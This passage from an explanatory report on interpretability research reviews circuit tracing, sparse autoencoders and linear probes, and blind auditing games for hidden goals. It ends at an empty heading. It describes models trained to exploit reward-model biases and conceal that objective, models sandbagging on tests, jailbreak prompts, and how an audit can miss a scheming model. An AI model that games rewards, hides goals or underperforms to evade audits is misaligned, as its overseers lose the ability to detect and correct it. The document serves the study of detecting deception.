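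A transformer's final score for each possible next word is the sum of contributions from all its components, apart from a scaling factor. Lieberum and colleagues could therefore calculate how much each component directly contributed to the correct letter's score. They then replaced a component's activation with one from a question with a different answer and measured how far the model's answer moved. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers, which are layers of neurons that alternate with attention. Only 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 per cent of the positive direct effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 together, they recovered most of the model's performance on the question that supplied the new activations.

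The heads fell roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter beside the right answer. A second group attends about equally to all the letters, and a third attends mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer is right. A fourth seems to amplify existing information. The researchers also found earlier heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. They did not investigate how Chinchilla knows which answer is right, so their circuit covers only the step from a known answer to its letter.

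The correct letter heads looked the easiest to explain. Lieberum and colleagues found that three directions were enough to describe how each head chooses where to attend, and suspected that these directions represented a position in a list, such as "second item". They tested this by changing the questions:

| Change | Result with the three directions |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between the answers, or no introduction | No significant difference |
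| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P | Recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla did the task badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing |

The test with random letters is the strongest evidence against the explanation. Chinchilla could still do the task, but "second item in a list" no longer described the heads well. They seem to use both general information about position and something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers wrote a short program to describe the heads, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right and that it might not predict how the heads behave with labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

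The project was also laborious. Lieberum and colleagues describe identifying and classifying components by hand as "very labor intensive" and recommend automating it. They had also rebuilt their software to handle a model of this size. The result was a partial explanation of one step in one kind of question. Their methods for finding important components worked at 70 billion parameters, but they had much more trouble working out what the components represented. This partly supports the infeasibility claim, although better tools might make components easier to interpret.

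### When other components compensate

Lieberum and colleagues were puzzled that the two components with the largest direct effects on Chinchilla's answer had much smaller effects when the researchers replaced the components' activations. Later components may have made up for the change.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this kind of compensation, also called self-repair, in language models. When researchers disabled a layer of attention heads, a later layer appeared to take over its function.

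Suppose a model's score for the right answer is 10. Head A contributes 4, head B contributes 1 and everything else contributes 5. If B increases its contribution to 4 whenever A is missing, the experiments give these results:

| Disabled | A | B | Everything else | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 | – |
| Head A | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Head B | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
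| Both | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Disabling head A lowers the score by 1, although A was contributing 4. Disabling the other head also lowers it by 1, so the two look equally important when researchers disable them one at a time. Disabling both together lowers the score by 5, while the separate falls add up to only 2.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. Other components compensated for many heads in the later layers, but imperfectly.

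Because of self-repair, a small effect from disabling a component is weak evidence that the component is unimportant. If researchers disable a component they suspect of helping a model deceive, and the model behaves as before, the component may still have been contributing to the deception. Disabling components in groups would help, but there are too many possible groups to test them all. Measuring each component's direct contribution to the output avoids the problem but misses its effects through later components. It is also unclear how much self-repair matters when nobody is interfering with the model. Lieberum and colleagues warn that the compensation might be a product of the experiment.

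### From a substitute model to a graph

Studies like the one on Chinchilla treat whole heads and layers as the parts of a circuit, but each of these can do many unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that uses features instead and produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features lead to one next word on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Train a dictionary of features.** A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Anthropic's version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
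2. **Substitute the features for the MLP layers.** This gives a replacement model that does its calculations with features. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in about 50 per cent of cases, on a test that left out the easiest predictions.
3. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** Researchers run the original model on the prompt, measure how far the features miss each MLP layer's real output, and add the difference back as an error term. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
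4. **Calculate the connections.** With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. Suppose the "Dallas" feature has a strength of 2 and its connection to "Texas" has a weight of 1.5. It then contributes 3 to "Texas". If an error term contributes 1, the total is 4, and a quarter of it has no explanation.
5. **Remove what matters least.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm typically removes about nine in ten of the features and other nodes, at a cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
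6. **Interpret and test the graph.** Researchers group similar features by hand and propose a mechanism. They then strengthen or suppress those features in the original model to see whether it responds as the graph predicts.

The error terms guarantee the exact match in step 3, so even a dictionary with no features would produce one, with a graph made up entirely of errors. A better measure is the share of the graph's important input that comes from features. More complete graphs score higher on this kind of measure, but they have more nodes and are harder to read. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70 and one with 236 nodes scored 0.87.

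The predictions were fairly accurate over short distances. A graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of disabling the first feature in the original model. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. A graph may therefore be right about each step but wrong about how an early change affects the final answer.

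Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the fraction isn't comparable to a test score. It also doesn't mean that they explained a quarter of the model, because even a successful graph covers only part of the computation behind one word.

### What attribution graphs leave out

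Because the method copies the attention patterns, its graphs can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as answers A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. The study of Chinchilla had the same gap, although it explained some of the attention that Anthropic's graph left out.

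Anthropic soon addressed part of this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which explains attention through pairs of features, one at the word the model is processing and one at the word it attends to. This adds missing information but makes the graphs more complicated. If each word has 100 active features, two words have 10,000 pairs. Attention can also depend on several heads at once. A later OpenAI paper about training more readable models says that, for this reason, Anthropic's method does not usually produce simple attention circuits.

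The error terms are a more serious problem for safety. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with strange spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. The transcoder had learned from more typical text and probably reconstructed this prompt badly. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts, for which the graphs are likely to be least informative.

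Graphs also normally show only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about somebody, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. They found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Such comparisons work if researchers already suspect which inactive features matter, but there are millions of inactive features.

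Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Ameisen and colleagues call a frontier model, was one of Anthropic's smaller models. Success on Haiku does not show that the method would work as well on Anthropic's most capable model.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the work on Claude because they don't have its weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. These models can be much smaller than Claude. For example, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* uses short factual prompts and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It does not claim that its results extend to larger models or long written reasoning.

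### Models trained to have simple circuits

Researchers can train a less tangled model instead of untangling an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

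The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86 per cent for the right answer. It replaced each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit instead, performance on the task fell sharply.

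One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit is a complete path from input to output, with no error terms.

The researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. To measure the depth, it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1, a nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives 0.2. After 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single open bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the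 full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

This is some of the best evidence against the infeasibility claim, because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that were not used to develop it. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted in detail because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Circuits for harder tasks still contained parts with several functions, and the researchers did not do full causal scrubbing.

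The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio held for larger models, matching an ordinary model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can be more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

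Better software could reduce the extra computation these models need, but probably not eliminate it. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. On the H100, a widely used chip, the units that do this can perform about 16 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the chip. When nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, the chip either spends time multiplying by zero or has to use its slower units. Gao and colleagues say that even specially designed hardware could not make these models as efficient as ordinary ones. They conclude that it will be infeasible to train interpretable frontier models this way, or to use the method to interpret existing ones fully.

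*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role on their own, far more than in ordinary models. This makes the sparse models easier to study, but does not reduce the compute needed to train them. It is unclear whether anyone has substantially reduced that compute since 2025.

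An option that takes less compute is to use a sparse model as a guide to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to resemble that of a single one, and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second task. They suggest training bridges only on important kinds of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would not fully reverse-engineer the model, but it might still provide evidence about safety. Training a bridge for deception would require good examples of deception.

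### Long reasoning and the use of tools

An attribution graph explains how a model predicts a single token. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and some also search the web, run programs or edit files. Haiku's graphs start with about a hundred active features per token. At that rate, a response of 10,000 tokens would have about a million features, with up to half a trillion direct connections between them. Even if researchers could remove 99.9 per cent of the features, they would still have a thousand to interpret.

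The model also usually samples each token from the probabilities it computes, and that token becomes part of its next input. Researchers who can explain the probabilities still can't predict which token will be sampled. If a model working as an agent makes 200 decisions, with a 0.1 per cent chance of doing something harmful at each, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 18 per cent, even though a graph of any single decision would show that it was almost certain to behave well. To explain the agent's behaviour, researchers have to account for unlikely choices as well as the usual one, and for what the model does after each of them.

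When a model uses tools, some causes of its behavior lie outside the network, like the recipe book in Segerie's example. If an agent saves notes and reads them the next day, its earlier output becomes part of the mechanism that produces its actions.

Written reasoning makes some of this easier because people can read it without special tools. Researchers could also look for where the outcome changed by rerunning the model many times from different points in the same response. If 5 per cent of runs started just before a certain sentence end in a harmful action, and 80 per cent of runs started just after it do, that sentence is a good place to begin tracing circuits. The number of graphs would then be manageable, but researchers would first need to know which behaviour to look for, and it would have to occur often enough to show up in the repeated runs.

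## Experiments that compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

The quality of a feature graph is limited by the dictionary that supplies its features. In 2023 and 2024, many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would produce dictionaries good enough to make language models understandable. In early 2025, several teams compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on tasks with known answers. The simpler methods usually performed better, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders.

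### Why sparse autoencoders raised hopes

A linear probe finds only the concept its trainer chose and needs labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, and one training run can produce millions of candidate features. Early papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model.

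In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders had trained only on text. Randomly chosen features were also significantly easier to explain than randomly chosen neurons. Some features concerned lying, power-seeking or security flaws in code, though the researchers warned that a model can represent lying without being deceptive.

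The dictionaries were far from complete. In the largest one, about 65 per cent of the entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs.

Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were much more likely to have a feature. Common chemical elements almost always had one, while rare elements usually did not. The researchers estimated that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active entries. This is a problem for safety work if the dangerous concepts are rare.

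A list of features can lack an entry for a concept and still contain the information that identifies it. For example, features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City, but someone who searched the list for New York City would not find it and might wrongly conclude that the model had no such concept.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with hard safety problems, they should already be useful for something. As a test task, the team chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about 9 billion parameters.

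To make the task difficult, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contained. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new disguises such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

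The team expected sparse autoencoders to do best on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe uses all the activations, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

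Smith and colleagues were unsure why this happened. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts that the model uses, or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary features. Accidental patterns can also have their own features, in which case using a short list of features does little to exclude them. The team was no longer confident that even a perfect sparse autoencoder would beat a linear probe here. The test is therefore weaker evidence about whether the features are real, but still good evidence about which tool to use. The team also cites work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour.

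### Probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might just have been a bad choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They varied the data in four ways that they thought might favour sparse autoencoders:

- **Scarce examples:** between 2 and 1,024 for training.
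- **Unbalanced examples:** between 5 and 95 per cent with the answer "yes".
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of them flipped.
- **Shifted data:** eight datasets with changes between training and testing, such as a translation into another language.

For the first two conditions, the researchers imagined someone who tries every available method, picks the one with the best score on a validation set, and then uses it on new data. Adding probes based on sparse autoencoders to a set of five ordinary methods brought no meaningful improvement. With plentiful, balanced data, a person with the added probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average than a person without them. An extra option can worsen results because a method sometimes gets a good validation score by luck.

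Validation scores are misleading if the labels are wrong or the data changes later, so for those conditions the researchers compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary linear probe. The sparse autoencoder again had no advantage. One of its features detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages. Other dictionaries therefore may not contain multilingual features like those found in Sonnet.

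The measured advantage of sparse autoencoders depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders when a probe could use information from the whole prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes reading sparse autoencoder features only at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when they used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, but fell to 8.7 per cent once the baselines could read the whole prompt too. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say this happened repeatedly and was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win".

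The DeepMind study and the study of 113 datasets are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. However, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, so its team had no obvious reason to want the autoencoders to fail. Kantamneni and colleagues also repeated their main tests on a model from Meta.

### Steering a model towards a concept

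In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tested control as well as detection, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma models. They took the concepts from the published labels of the autoencoders' own features, which should have helped the autoencoders.

One of the simple alternatives was difference in means. Researchers average the activations for texts that contain a concept, then subtract the average for texts that don't. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction for the concept is (2, 0). This took 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. A language model can write those examples for less than a cent.

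In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was zero if any of the three was zero, so a fluent essay about the Golden Gate Bridge would score zero if the user had asked for a recipe.

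| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5, perfect = 1) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
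| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Much of the detection failure came from bad feature labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so this test is a weak measure of how well a method captures abstract ideas.

Nearly every method that added a direction to the activations steered the model poorly, and the linear probe did worse than the sparse autoencoder. The best of these methods, which Wu and colleagues designed, scored 0.543. Prompting, a black-box method, clearly did better, which supports the low-returns claim more than the detection results do. This result is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to deceive its developers, because prompting relies on the model's cooperation.

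In 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They suspected that the published labels caused the weak steering, so they matched features with tags that people had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For example, a feature might be labeled "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and seldom in others. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On topics from several forums, the autoencoders roughly matched *AxBench*'s figure for LoRA, about 0.6 on the larger model, compared with their original score of below 0.2, but prompting still worked better.

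This shows that some features are much better controls than *AxBench* suggested. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so we can infer little from the result about a concept that somebody chooses in advance. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so the new topics may have been easier, and LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The method needs labelled data, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

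### Newer designs

Later designs try to correct known faults in the original sparse autoencoders, including feature absorption. A dictionary might have one entry for US states and another for Texas. If the Texas entry already includes the fact that Texas is a state, the "US state" entry can stay inactive whenever a text mentions Texas, which reduces the number of active entries. Someone using the "US state" entry to detect mentions of states would then miss Texas without any warning. An entry for deception could miss one kind of deception for the same reason.

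Smith and colleagues thought that the Matryoshka autoencoder, a 2024 design, had made substantial progress on absorption. But when Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including Matryoshka, the newer ones were only slightly better for probing, and the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, since newer designs had reduced it without a matching improvement in probing.

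Transcoders, which Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, may be easier to interpret than sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) makes that claim, but beating sparse autoencoders does not show that transcoders beat linear probes. Smith and colleagues expected neither transcoders nor sparse autoencoders to transform the field soon. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 do not show that any newer design consistently beats the simple baselines on known concepts.

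### Whether the features belong to the model

Performing worse than a probe would matter less if a sparse autoencoder's features were the concepts that the model really uses. One way to check is to train two autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only their random initial weights. If the model has one true set of features, both autoencoders should learn most of it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared the dictionaries of features learned in separate training runs. For a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each dictionary, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They found the same problem in three language models, and it was worse for a newer design called TopK than for the original one. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than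 a complete list of what the model uses. If an auditor finds no feature for deception in one dictionary, another training run might still have found one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that an autoencoder's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

In tests on artificial data, researchers know the true features because they create them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. Real activations might be easier or harder than the artificial data, but the result shows that a good reconstruction does not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features.

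In the usual automated test of whether a feature is interpretable, a language model describes the texts that activate the feature, and the description is scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied such tests to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An untrained network still gives similar activations to repeated uses of the same word, so a dictionary can contain an entry for "bank" that is easy to describe. A high score may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

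This seems to conflict with Marks's observation that most features from a small network with randomised weights had no obvious pattern. Both could be right if very simple features score highly and the scores don't capture the richer features that training produces. Either way, a high score alone is weak evidence that the model uses a feature.

A dictionary can also have excellent average readability even though most of its description of any ordinary text is unreadable. Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which most entries each represent one particular pair of words, while a few unreadable entries account for nearly all of the reconstruction. They recommend giving more weight to the entries that are active most often.

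### What the autoencoder leaves out

The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. Because variance is a squared quantity, the error could typically be about 59 per cent as large as the activations' distance from their average. Researchers sometimes call this remainder "dark matter", and they could ignore it if it were only noise.

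Smith and colleagues tested this by training linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. The scores fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by about 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the original activations would score a harmful prompt lower than a harmless one in about one pair in 1,000, compared with about one pair in 20 for a probe on the reconstruction. Additional training on chat conversations reduced this drop only to about 0.04.

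So the error contained information about harmful intent, and this information mattered most when the prompts changed. The attribution graph of the disguised request for password-stealing software had a similar gap. The loss of performance in GPT-4 showed that the missing part can be important even when it looks small.

The training objective is probably part of the cause. An autoencoder reduces its average error most by learning common patterns, so training does little to favor entries for rare ones. Larger dictionaries would help, but the relationship between frequency and dictionary size suggests they would have to be enormous to cover very rare concepts. Researchers can measure the error on each prompt to see when the features are an especially poor guide, but they can't tell from its size whether the missing part is harmless.

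### What the comparisons rule out

The experiments show that current sparse autoencoders are not generally the best way to detect or control a concept that people can already name and illustrate with examples. They don't show that a model's internals are useless for safety, since linear probes and difference in means also use those internals and did very well at detection. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how good linear probes were, and thought developers could already use them to monitor frontier models with little compute.

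When a simple method does well on a task, a complicated method's success on the same task is less impressive. The result also suggests that fewer tasks need the complicated method than researchers thought. This is fair evidence that sparse autoencoders are less useful than expected, but it does not automatically apply to every way of studying a model's internals.

The success of a linear probe has little bearing on the infeasibility claim, since it doesn't show that an explanation is impossible. The results on random seeds and artificial data are more relevant, because a complete explanation has to identify the right components. These results are a serious problem for reverse engineering with today's sparse autoencoders, but they don't rule out better dictionaries or approaches that can work without a dictionary, such as weight-sparse models.

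### Finding things that nobody has labelled

The case for sparse autoencoders is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for. The linear probe for harmful intent depended on thousands of labeled prompts, and researchers can't label examples of a problem nobody has thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues make this distinction in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

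The DeepMind team found an example while preparing its data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a detector could do well without learning anything about harm. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probe. This made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoder, and Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, without reading through the data.

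A simpler method may have worked there too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from AI writing, where the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A sparse autoencoder feature for punctuation revealed the flaw. But running an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text could also have revealed it, because punctuation activated the probe most strongly.

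However, the probe needs two labelled groups to compare, and its single direction may mix several clues that an autoencoder can list separately. Public websites such as Neuronpedia also save work by providing ready-made descriptions of many autoencoder features, though the descriptions are sometimes wrong.

Sparse autoencoders had a clearer success on a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one autoencoder feature conflicted with many of the labels and often seemed to be right. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature did considerably better than a linear probe, perhaps because the autoencoder had not trained on the faulty labels. Over all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate, and the probe could also be used to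 find mislabelled sentences.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find where two language models perform differently. It trains the autoencoder on representations of words in context, together with the probabilities the models give them. A feature might group the words in a particular kind of sentence that one model predicts better than the other. This could be useful for evaluation, but it sorts text and performance data and doesn't explain how either model works. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about their own debugging, from which they learned more about the dataset than about Gemma.

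Discovery is also harder to score than detection. A researcher who finds an interesting feature can't tell how many important ones remain unfound, and it is easy to mistake a plausible explanation of a feature for a discovery. A fair test requires a fact that someone else knows and has hidden from the researchers, and a rival team that looks for it with simpler tools. Auditing games work roughly this way.

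## Tests of whether interpretability can find hidden goals and deception

In his May 2025 post on deceptive AI, Nanda gives six reasons for the reliability claim:

- Interpretability tools miss things. Sparse autoencoders leave part of the activations unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they do find.
- There is no answer key for what happens inside a model, so researchers have to measure progress with proxies of varying quality.
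- Models seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and half-learned rules of thumb. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he can't be sure.
- It is hard to prove that something is absent. An inspector who finds no deception may simply have missed it.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones. Nanda thinks researchers can scale the methods up, but probably only with a lot of help from AI systems, which would make mistakes of their own.
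- Models might become opaque to the tools.

Nanda isn't very confident in this conclusion, because he doesn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover. He says his tentative 99.9 per cent threshold for high reliability isn't key to his argument. He thinks black-box methods have equally deep problems, since a model can recognise a test or pretend to obey. The reliability claim is therefore not a reason to replace white-box tests with black-box ones.

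### What a clean audit proves

Better tools would help with several of these problems, but it would still be hard to prove that a model is not scheming. If 100 out of 1,000 models are scheming, and an audit detects 75 per cent of them and flags no others, then 925 models pass, including 25 schemers. A model that passes has a 2.7 per cent chance of scheming, compared with 10 per cent before the audit. To bring the chance down to 0.1 per cent, the audit would have to detect about 99.1 per cent of schemers.

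A positive result is more informative. If the same audit wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the honest models, it would flag 75 schemers and 9 honest models, so a flagged model would have an 89 per cent chance of scheming. Nanda is likewise more optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

Developers would also need evidence that an audit catches 99.1 per cent of schemers. To be 95 per cent confident of this, they would have to test it on about 330 known schemers similar to the ones they are worried about, and it would have to catch them all. They could combine weaker audits instead, but this helps only if the audits miss different schemers, and deception that one tool can't detect may be hard for the others to detect too.

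A commenter under Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part. Any deception in the other 0.1 per cent would then do no harm, and nobody would have to prove that the unused part was harmless.

Nanda answered that this would not work with what researchers currently call understanding. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction might carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its features, and the features might not mean quite what their labels suggest. He thought a stricter definition of understanding might fix this. But an explanation of 99.9 per cent of a model would probably include a very long list of rules of thumb, and he did not know what could emerge from combining many parts that each make sense alone. He also thought there was a more than 0.1 per cent chance that a superintelligence could smuggle something past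 people who thought they understood it.

His main objection was that nobody knows how to reach 99.9 per cent. The damage to GPT-4 when OpenAI replaced just one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction suggests that researchers are far from that figure. The commenter's suggestion answers the problem of absence well, but researchers would first have to come close to refuting the infeasibility claim.

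### Blind tests with a planted goal

When a company audits a model before release, nobody knows what the audit should find, so nobody can tell how good it was. An auditing game solves this by having one team train a hidden trait into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the trait is, try to find it.

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, they trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, if a reward model favored long answers, a model with this objective would pad its answers even when users wanted short ones. They also trained the model not to reveal the objective.

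The auditing teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The DeepMind report adds that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without this access failed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders did help to extract the goal, and it treats the auditing game as a real test of whether researchers can understand a model.

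This is encouraging for audits in general, but less so for interpretability. Marks and colleagues planted the goal partly by training the model on documents, so the training data contained clues to it. A developer also has its own training data, but if a model developed a goal nobody intended, that data might contain no documents about it. Four teams are also too few to estimate a success rate. Even if they had been a random sample of audits, three successes out of four would be consistent with a true rate from about 19 to 99 per cent.

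*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one auditing team tried to identify which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors could not identify these models with black-box access alone. Sparse autoencoders and probes later showed some promise, but the researchers tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the tools would have succeeded in the game. The team could not play again once it knew the answers, so the researchers could not calculate a detection rate.

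### White-box and black-box tools in AuditBench

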